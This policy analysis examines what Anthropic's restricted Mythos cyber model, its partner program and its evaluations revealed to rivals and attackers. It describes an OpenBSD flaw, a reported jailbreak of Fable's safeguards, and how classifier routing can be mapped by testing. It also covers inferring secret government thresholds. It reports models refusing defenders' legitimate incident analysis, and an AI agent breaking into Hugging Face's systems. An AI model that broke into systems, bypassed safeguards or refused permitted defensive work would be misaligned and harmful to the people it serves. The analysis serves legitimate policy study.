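Rivals first heard about Mythos through a leak in March 2026, when Fortune reported on internal Anthropic documents, including a draft announcement that described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. The documents placed it in a new tier "larger than Opus", then Anthropic's top range, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a survey of Chinese commentary. Anyone following AI news could therefore know, at least a week before the official announcement, that the model existed, what field it was strong in and roughly where it ranked.

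Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company did not plan to release the model generally, because attackers with the model's skills could severely damage economies, public safety and national security. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less risky model first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that roughly 50 organisations, many of them makers of important software, would meanwhile use Mythos to find and repair flaws.

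A technical post published the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write exploits, which are working attacks that take advantage of a flaw. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos wrote 181 exploits, compared with two by Opus 4.6.

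Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps in the data that another computer has received, so that it can resend the missing parts. An attacker could reply with a position so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed. OpenBSD would then treat that position as both before the gap and after the last data received. It would delete the only entry on its list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash. A thousand searches of OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

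Anthropic withheld the model itself. It also withheld the details of more than 99 per cent of the flaws, because nobody had repaired them yet. For some of these flaws it published a hash, which is a digital fingerprint of a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that the company already had the finding in April. Until then, the hash shows only that some document exists. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

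The descriptions that accompanied the hashes revealed more. Carlini and colleagues discussed one unrepaired flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program that lets several virtual computers share one real machine. They did not name the program, but they said that it was written in a memory-safe programming language, which prevents most memory errors, and that the flaw was in one of the places where the code bypasses that protection. Few widely used programs fit that description, so an attacker would have known roughly where to search.

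### What each announcement gave away

For each of the five things a restriction can reveal, the table lists what the two companies published. The last column shows what a rival would have known if Anthropic had given the same organisations access to Mythos without explaining why.

| | GPT-2 announcement | Mythos announcement | Mythos with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the leak |
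| Field | Deceptive text | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Yes, from the leak and the choice of partners |
| Strength | Size, test scores and samples | Test scores, examples of flaws and cost of searches | Better than Opus 4.6, but no figures |
| When | No training date | Anthropic had been testing it for about a month | A rough date, from the leak |
| How | Design, training objective and source of data | No special training; a procedure for searching code | Almost nothing |

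Rivals learned mostly about Mythos's strength from its announcement. They learned little about how Anthropic had built the model, but that little may have been useful. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos to attack software, and that the skill had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A rival could conclude that it needed no special dataset and should keep improving its coding models. Every leading developer was already doing that, so the news probably changed few plans.

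The post also described how Anthropic had used the model. A copy of Mythos ranked each file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Other copies then searched the most promising files in isolated test environments, and a final copy checked their reports. Anyone could follow this procedure with a different model.

In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) narrowed down what had worried Anthropic. Mythos was good at finding complex flaws, but the main concern was its ability to turn flaws into attack components and combine those into a complete attack. A rival could learn from the paper which skill to measure in its own models.

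### Small models, given the right code

By 9 April AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software flaws, had tested whether much weaker models could spot the flaws that Anthropic had featured. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, explained in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that AISLE cut out the relevant code, added some context about what it did, and asked cheap public models to assess it. All eight models found the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including the smallest, which used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One of the eight models recovered the full chain of reasoning, and another classified the code as secure.

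Critics replied that AISLE had done the hard part for the models by showing them where to look. One commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw, rather than finding the needle in a haystack. The models also raised many false alarms. When AISLE showed six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, they reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. A tool that did this across a whole operating system would overwhelm its users with false reports.

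The small models also fell short of Mythos at planning an attack. The attack on FreeBSD required over 1,000 bytes, but the flaw let an attacker deliver only about 304 at a time. Mythos spread the attack over 15 requests. None of the small models produced this solution, though several produced other approaches, which AISLE did not test.

Fort answered the point about searching in *System Over Model*. He built a simple scanner that had cheap models read the entire core of FreeBSD and OpenBSD, and reported that it found real bugs, including Anthropic's main example, without anyone picking out the code for it. That weakens the objection considerably but doesn't remove it, because Fort chose those two systems after Anthropic had announced that they contained flaws. He also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since AISLE's business depends on the idea that a good system for directing models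 matters more than the model.

A broader review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), partly supports both sides. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit-writing, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch could not tell how much better Mythos was than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262 per cent above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the extra searching might explain the rise. In curl, a data-transfer program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

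The restriction was therefore fairly good evidence of how well Mythos could build attacks, but poor evidence of how well it could find flaws. It did not show that only Mythos could find such flaws.

AISLE's experiment also shows how announcing a restriction can create an attention hazard. Specialists already knew that AI could find flaws, and AISLE had been using it that way since mid-2025. But a less expert person who read about Mythos could have learned that this worked, and then learned from AISLE that public models could do some of it for a few cents.

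### How soon others caught up

OpenAI was already finishing a similar model the day of the announcement and planned to offer it to a small set of companies, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). So Anthropic's warning cannot have prompted OpenAI to build the model, though it might have affected how or when OpenAI released it.

By mid-May the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had found that a newer version of Mythos outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Epoch found that GPT-5.5 was very close to an early version of Mythos but well behind the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Some people had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Outsiders who can't use a model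 may not know which version a test result describes.

In June the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2. Researchers considered it on par with Mythos in some bug-finding tasks, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Mythos's lead was least certain in finding bugs, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could also build attacks. The clearest sign that a rival had caught up at attacks came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. That was four months after Mythos was announced, whereas a public copy of GPT-2 appeared just over six months after GPT-2's announcement.

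### Reactions in China

Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic. ChinaTalk describes their mood as "slightly-grudging esteem" and found few who loudly doubted the model's abilities.

Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, thought that withholding Mythos would leave rivals knowing less. Weaker developers often train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. If companies stopped selling their best models, it argued, weaker developers would lose those outputs and also struggle to learn how the models solved problems. This is a fair objection to the view that the announcement only helped rivals, because a general release would have let them run any test they liked on Mythos.

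Analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried about China's cyber defences. The country's banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same software as everyone else, but Chinese security firms could not use Mythos to repair it.

More practical responses appeared in June. On 16 June, nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology firms attended a seminar, co-organised by a centre at Tsinghua University, on the financial risks of Mythos, according to Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos’ threat to finance* (2026). On 24 June, the cybersecurity firm 360 Security Technology announced what it called a domestic answer to Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The firm's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China must not leave in American hands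 alone, according to Shen's *Mutually assured disruption?* (2026).

Zhou claimed the new tool had found 3,432 flaws, 105 of which the government had confirmed. He admitted it was 20 to 30 per cent less capable than American models, according to *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026). *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a wider effort by security firms and state universities to build AI agents and train specialists.

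Chinese officials were worried too. Before a summit planned for September, they drafted possible sanctions on American AI firms, to be used only if Washington acted first, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities.

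Chinese regulators and security officials clearly noticed Mythos. Showing that it changed Chinese research is much harder, and speeches and product launches are weak evidence of state spending. The 360 tool appeared 11 weeks after the announcement, which was long enough to adapt an existing product and compare it to Mythos, but probably not to develop a comparable model from scratch. A large cybersecurity firm would probably have launched an AI bug-finder in 2026 anyway. Zhipu had probably begun work on GLM-5.2 before April, since a leading model usually takes months to develop.

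Other events could also have prompted these responses. In late March, Anthropic accidentally published over 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, and one security researcher said this would help adversaries catch up. The Tsinghua seminar took place four days after the US order of 12 June that cut off foreign access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and 360's launch followed eight days later. That order may have influenced both events more than Anthropic's decision in April did. Officials also resented that Anthropic denied China access to Mythos even for ordinary use, but they could have resented this without inferring anything from the restriction.

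### When looking dangerous pays

Some AI researchers dismissed the decision to withhold GPT-2 as a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, and Anthropic faced the same accusation. Founder Park imagined Anthropic charging companies for safety from attack, since "collecting protection money makes money too". The Decoder quotes Simon Willison, who thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz but expected that Anthropic's caution was warranted.

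Outsiders who can't determine a company's motives can still ask how often it would restrict a harmless model. Suppose again that one new model in five is dangerous and that developers restrict all of those. If they also restrict one harmless model in ten for the publicity, the chance that a restricted model is dangerous is only 71 per cent. If they restrict one harmless model in four, the chance falls to 50 per cent. The GPT-2 case gave observers in 2026 some reason to treat a restriction as weaker evidence of danger.

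The discount doesn't apply to evidence that others can check. The maintainers of OpenBSD had repaired the 27-year-old flaw by the time Anthropic announced it, so Anthropic could not have invented it. The hashes made bluffing riskier, because Anthropic would be embarrassed if it failed to produce the documents. But outsiders could not check most of its claims. flyingpenguin (2026), a briefing for company boards that challenges the case for withholding Mythos, points out that Anthropic had shown fixes for only 75 of 23,019 reported flaws, and that its headline accuracy figure covered only the 8 per cent that a human had checked. Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said it was hard to judge the model's significance without more hands-on testing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public*.

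A developer that wants publicity also has a reason to publish impressive results. Cyber Zen Heart, a Chinese technology account that ChinaTalk translates, observed that Anthropic would not let people use its strongest model but was telling them exactly how strong it was. These results persuade customers, and rivals can use them to judge how far behind they are.

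## Giving some users access and not others

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from most customers but gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. When a company gives only some users access, outsiders may find out who those users are, what rules they had to satisfy and what they did with the model. If the company gave no one access, outsiders would learn only that it was holding the model back.

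Anthropic named eleven outside partners: Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the Linux Foundation, and the bank JPMorganChase. Rivals learned little from the names because Anthropic had already announced that the field was cybersecurity. Without the announcement, they would have been able to infer the field from the list.

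The list may have been more useful to attackers. Someone who had been saving unpublished flaws in Windows or iOS could guess that Microsoft and Apple would soon find them, and exploit them before they were fixed. An attacker could also look for companies missing from the list, whose software might stay vulnerable for longer.

Anthropic did not disclose most of the other participants' names. It added about 150 organisations on 2 June but declined to identify them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Financial Times nevertheless reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) noted the same day. IBM had announced its membership two weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*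 (2026) said that the new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware.

Each partner is another place from which an adversary might steal or buy the use of the model. Suppose each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance per year of letting this happen. The chance that at least one does so within a year is then 22 per cent with 50 partners and 63 per cent with 200. Anthropic makes new partners meet security requirements before they get access, but for 200 partners to carry the same total risk as the original 50, each would have to be about a quarter as likely to let this happen.

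Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Their eagerness was weak evidence of the model's strength, because while some may have heard good things from partners, the announcement alone gave anyone who read it a reason to ask.

### Counting patches

Better evidence comes from what partners do with a model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) cites Mozilla's report that it used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. Companies usually record repaired flaws in a public database, so anyone can count them even if the company doesn't advertise its results.

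The economist Thomas Mosk did this in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (November 2026). He compared 13 firms that had access (the eleven named partners, Anthropic itself and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of the 267 could join at any point, and their exclusion was not evidence about Mythos. Mosk measured how many flaws each firm published per month in the six months before and the six months after the launch.

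Before the launch, the firms with access each published about 29 flaws per month. Afterwards, relative to the Chinese firms, their disclosures rose by about 120 per cent, or 36 more flaws per firm per month, and their disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150 per cent. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm per month. Mosk concludes that, compared with the excluded firms, those with access roughly doubled the number of latent flaws they removed from their software. He could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

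The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because most are much smaller and they work under different disclosure rules. The increase was only about 40 per cent relative to 26 large firms outside China, but that comparison ends after two months because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. The increase relative to the Chinese firms was also modest in those two months and grew later, so the shorter period probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

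Mythos also changed what outside researchers did. They search companies' software for flaws and sell what they find, and they did not have access to the model. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on the partners' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it, and about two and a half times as many in software from other companies outside China. Part of the fall may continue an earlier decline. Total outside reports to the partners still roughly tripled because new researchers joined. A rival tracking only the established researchers could have guessed that the partners' own teams had become hard to compete with.

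Attackers do not seem to have rushed to exploit flaws in partners' software before they were fixed. The number of these flaws that attackers exploited did not change detectably, although the data are so sparse that Mosk can rule out a doubling but not a smaller increase.

A rival counting patches would have found it much harder to discover Glasswing without the list of partners. The partners' disclosures nearly doubled in March, while they were testing Mythos before the public announcement. But these firms had accounted for only about 9 per cent of all published flaws, so someone who didn't know which companies to watch would have seen a small rise in a noisy total.

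Patch counts are also a poor estimate of how many flaws a model has found. Mosk's figures imply about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms, whereas Anthropic said within weeks of the launch that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them still unpublished. A rival could have learned more about Mythos's output from Anthropic's updates than from patch counts.

### Vetting rules and paired models

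OpenAI similarly vets security researchers and organisations before giving them its stronger cyber tools. RUSI mentions two tiers, GPT‑5.5 Trusted Access for Cyber and GPT‑5.5 Cyber, whose names alone show that the field is cybersecurity. RUSI also reports that some researchers don't understand what type of access they have. This confusion limits what they can reveal to others, but it also makes it harder for them to judge what the model can do.

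Anthropic now runs separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists, so outsiders can tell that it worries about misuse in both fields. Membership reveals less than it did under Glasswing, because since October 2026 the cyber programme has covered ordinary products such as Opus 5.5 as well as the Mythos models. Outsiders can't tell from a bank's membership which model it needed.

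Developers show most clearly what they consider dangerous when they release one model in two versions. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Behold Mythos!* also lists requests about building cutting-edge AI. Mythos 5 launched without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic planned to offer selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards.

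Anyone with an account can find these boundaries by testing, because Fable's users see a notice when Opus takes over. At first, Anthropic showed no notice for switches related to distillation. AI researchers objected that this misled users, and Anthropic made those switches visible on 11 June, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Silent switching would have made the boundary harder to find, but honest users would not have known which model had answered them.

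A change in what a developer restricts can be especially revealing. Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, whereas Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. Anthropic explained that models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although they had no explicit training for the task. Even without this explanation, a rival could have suspected from the wider restrictions that the new model was much better at biology.

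But a blocked topic doesn't prove that the model has a dangerous ability, because Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block too much. This let it release the model quickly, and it expected to narrow them later. A rival that maps what the classifiers block learns what worries Anthropic, but some of the blocked requests are harmless.

Rivals can also test the public version, whereas nobody outside the partner group could test Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions involved no switch to Opus, and that in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos 5. A rival could therefore measure the shared model's coding and reasoning directly. Since Mythos Preview's cyber skills had emerged from those general abilities, such tests would help a rival estimate the skills that Fable's safeguards block.

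With the next generations, rivals hardly needed to estimate. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for the unrestricted versions on the sensitive tasks:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 61.7% | 76.3% | 67.6% |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 78.3% | 89.6% | 81.3% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 85.1% | 82.6% |

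A rival can see from these figures how fast the restricted abilities are improving, and that they improved more in cybersecurity than in protein design. It can also see that Opus 5.5, a general product, beats the earlier restricted model on all three tests with its safeguards off. Anthropic could have released both versions without publishing these figures.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the Commerce Department barred foreign access to them. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company shut out all its customers because it could not easily separate foreign customers from the rest. Unlike Glasswing's rules, the order restricted access by nationality rather than intended use, so it did not identify any field as dangerous.

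The letter did not give details of the security concern either, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Outsiders had to choose between several explanations:

- **A serious hole in the safeguards.** The Stimson Center reports that Amazon had alerted senior White House officials to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. If it was serious, a rival or criminal would learn that Fable's protections could fail and that it was worth looking for the method if the model came back.
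- **A minor hole and an overreaction.** Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a narrow jailbreak. It said that a demonstration had found only a few simple flaws, which other public models could also find. On this account, a rival would learn almost nothing about the model, but something about how little it took for Washington to act.
- **Political pressure.** Anthropic had recently clashed with the government over military uses of its models. RUSI saw the order partly as a way of making an example of the company, and the Stimson Center also raised the possibility of a political motive. If this was the main reason, the order was no evidence about the model's abilities.

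The first two explanations could both start from Amazon's warning, and they differ mainly in how much the jailbreak mattered. Political hostility could also have made officials take a small problem more seriously. Anthropic's account and the timing of Amazon's warning make it less likely that the government had discovered some unannounced ability, though the letter didn't rule that out.

Because there were so many possible reasons for the order, a rival should have changed its view of the model's capabilities only slightly. It could learn more from the launch announcement, which had already described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cyber capabilities in the world. Anthropic's defence may have been more useful to an attacker than the order was, because it outlined the jailbreak for anyone who wanted to try it later. To show how trivial the jailbreak was, the company said that it essentially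 consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

The government eventually lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations with official approval, and Fable 5 also returned. This is better evidence of a problem that the two sides could fix or had exaggerated than of a danger inherent in the model.

### The case for giving defenders a head start

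Landolt and colleagues use a game to explain why a developer might accept these leaks. An attacker needs to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. A better model speeds up both sides, but the defender has more steps to complete.

The game gives each side a weekly chance of completing each step, depending on which model it has. If the chance is 0.31, for example, the step takes an average of 1/0.31, or 3.2 weeks. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives these averages:

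| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a repair after | Attacker has an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Everybody | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defenders only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

The defender usually wins only if it gets the new model first. In the full game, with two flaws, the developer does best by giving defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. Compared with an immediate public release, this cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

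Those figures are uncertain because the weekly chances are estimates by five simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT‑5.1, and the 24 weeks also depend on an assumed cost of delay. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates in a version with one flaw, early access was still the best choice in 95 per cent of trials for Mythos, but the typical window was only 12 weeks. The model therefore supports a head start more strongly than any particular length. Fable 5 came out nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, but its safeguards kept the cyber abilities from the public, so the partners' head start continued.

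In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that restricting a model delays only people who cannot get a similar one another way. A state may steal the model, distil it or build its own, while a hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may have to wait. If attackers find substitutes faster than most defenders do, the restriction gives attackers an advantage.

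Commey cites a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but safeguards meant to stop attackers made the models refuse, because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM‑5.2, which they could run on their own machines.

In Commey's model, a head start works only if the chosen defenders put protections in place before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)), where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protections, λ is the rate at which attackers acquire a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's illustrative baseline of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a 168-day head start succeeds 58 per cent of the time. If defenders are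 slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers fast (λ = 4), even a full year succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and extending it hardly helps.

Neither model lets the attacker learn anything from the decision to restrict access. Landolt and colleagues' attacker sees every move the defender makes and can work backwards from a published repair to the flaw. But it knows from the start how capable the new AI model is, so it learns nothing from the length of the head start. Commey's attackers can work to find a substitute, but they do not try harder after seeing whom the developer has let in. Commey also leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders.

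The formula gives a rough idea of how much these omissions matter. In the example of 200 partners, each with a 0.5 per cent annual chance of letting an adversary use the AI model, leaks would add about 1 to λ, roughly doubling it. The chance that a 168-day head start succeeds would fall from 58 per cent to about 49 per cent. A rival that worked twice as hard after reading the announcement would have the same effect. On these assumptions, giving defenders early access still helps, but less than either model predicts.

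## Publishing, redacting and classifying evaluation results

Outside testers may also get access to a withheld model, and some publish their results. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview after Anthropic announced it in April 2026, then compared it with OpenAI's GPT‑5.5. One set of tests requires a model to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden "flag". On the hardest of these tasks, GPT‑5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured performance*.

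The institute had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and it estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT‑5.5 in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No model had done so before Mythos.

### What a rival learns from the scores

Anyone can tell from these figures what field the models' capabilities are in and roughly how strong they are. Both models passed about 70 per cent of tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Comparing these results with an in-house model's takes more work, but a rival can use a public model as a reference point. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 network steps and Mythos Preview completed 22. A rival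 could build a similar network, adjust it until Opus 4.6 completed about half the steps, and see how many its own model completed.

The scores also show almost no gap between the two developers. The 2.8-point difference on the hardest tasks was within the margin of error. The institute had reported 73 per cent for Mythos Preview in April, so its two figures for that model differed by more than 2.8 points. On the network test, one model succeeded three times and the other twice, the most even split possible for five successes.

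Shah reports that a newer version of Mythos captured the network in 6 of 10 attempts in May. Even that improvement might have been luck, because if the two versions' nine successes were distributed at random among their 20 attempts, the newer one would get at least six about 18 per cent of the time. But the newer version also captured a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had failed to do, so it was probably better.

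The most useful news for a third developer may have been that two companies reached this level within weeks of each other. Suppose the developer had thought the skill equally likely to require an unusual method or to come with general progress. If a second company had a 10 per cent chance of matching Mythos so soon if an unusual method was needed, and a 60 per cent chance if general progress was enough, GPT‑5.5's results would raise the probability of general progress from 50 to 86 per cent. The third developer would then have good reason to expect the same skill from its own next model.

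The institute also sees attack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder. Anthropic had said much the same about Mythos, but the institute has no model to sell. The institute reported that Mythos was still improving at 100 million tokens, the most it tried on the networks, so a rival could expect to get better results by using more tokens.

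Published trends also reveal the pace of progress. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. Over a year, the slower rate means almost a threefold increase and the faster one almost sixfold. The institute tracks the trend to help governments prepare, but a laboratory can also use it to decide how much to invest.

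### The evidence Anthropic removed

In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic let METR see training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, though with substantial uncertainty.

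According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching this conclusion. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed might help other developers move faster.

That reason is only weak evidence that Anthropic knows something useful that it thinks its rivals don't, because almost any company would say the same about its internal data, whether the data contained a breakthrough or just ordinary computing budgets. The topics of the redactions are more revealing. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks but left in the finding that METR had seen none that would prevent further acceleration. A rival could infer that Anthropic had useful data on bottlenecks and that the data looked encouraging. METR tried to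 describe what was missing, but found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

The redactions probably protected Anthropic's methods quite well, but they did not hide the result, which could persuade another developer to put more of its computing power into automating research.

Readers couldn't judge the redacted evidence for themselves, which matters because METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Someone who thinks the true figure is 1.3 would have very different expectations for the next year from someone who thinks it is 3, and the published evidence isn't enough to decide between the two figures.

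A risk report that Anthropic published in August shows what a summary can leave out. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader could reasonably have guessed 1.3 from that. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, described as more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

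METR had access to both versions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A House of Commons committee has asked to see the full November assessment. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, declined on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a case for keeping commercial secrets out of print does not justify withholding them from a committee. That seems right, since the committee does not develop AI. Anthropic could still worry that someone on the committee would leak the report, but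 letting members read it in a secure room would reduce that risk.

### A secret threshold

The US government keeps secret both its cyber tests of AI models and the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Under section 3(a) of the White House order of 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer can't look up the threshold, so the law firm Latham & Watkins told companies they should expect to ask the government.

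Keeping the threshold secret is sensible because a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below it, and an adversary could learn what level of skill American officials fear. But outsiders could still estimate the threshold if they could see which models crossed it.

Suppose a rival has its own test, scored from 0 to 100, which ranks models in the same order as the government's. The rival initially thinks the threshold for being covered could be anywhere from 40 to 100 on its scale. As each model becomes available, the rival scores it and checks whether the government has designated it as covered.

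| Model | Rival's score | Designated? | Where the threshold could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | No | 55 to 100 |
| B | 82 | Yes | 55 to 82 |
| C | 68 | No | 68 to 82 |
| D | 75 | Yes | 68 to 75 |

Four models have narrowed the range from 60 points to 7, and the two that the government did not designate helped the rival as much as the two it did. The rival was lucky in where the models scored, because a model narrows the range most when its score is near the middle of what remains. If scores fall at random across the original range, *n* models leave, on average, 2/(*n* + 2) of that range. Four models would then leave 20 points and ten would leave 10.

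The rival's test would also be imperfect. If its scores could be off by 5 points in either direction, the rival could conclude only that the threshold was above 63 (from model C) and below 80 (from model D), a range of 17 points instead of 7.

In reality, the rival can't fill in the third column, because the government has not published a list of designated models. Officials finished the framework for applying the threshold by their August deadline but planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), although The Next Web noted that it was not classified. A week later, the administration still had not identified the models the framework was likely to cover, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The framework was still unpublished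 on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in Lawfare that the models it covered were unknown.

Rivals can still learn about the government's threshold from the releases it restricts. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 to a small group of partners and said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. Officials approved a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Once GPT‑5.6 was widely available, a rival could test it and learn roughly what level of ability had made officials cautious. But the government made its request before it had finished its framework, so such tests may reveal little about the threshold officials use now.

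A rival that sees only the side effects of designation learns much less from their absence than from a model's absence from a public list. Suppose half of all designations leave a visible trace, and models without a designation never do. After scoring models A and B in the example, the rival would think there was a 48 per cent chance that model C was above the threshold. Seeing no trace of a designation for model C would lower that to 32 per cent, whereas a public list that omitted the model would lower it to zero.

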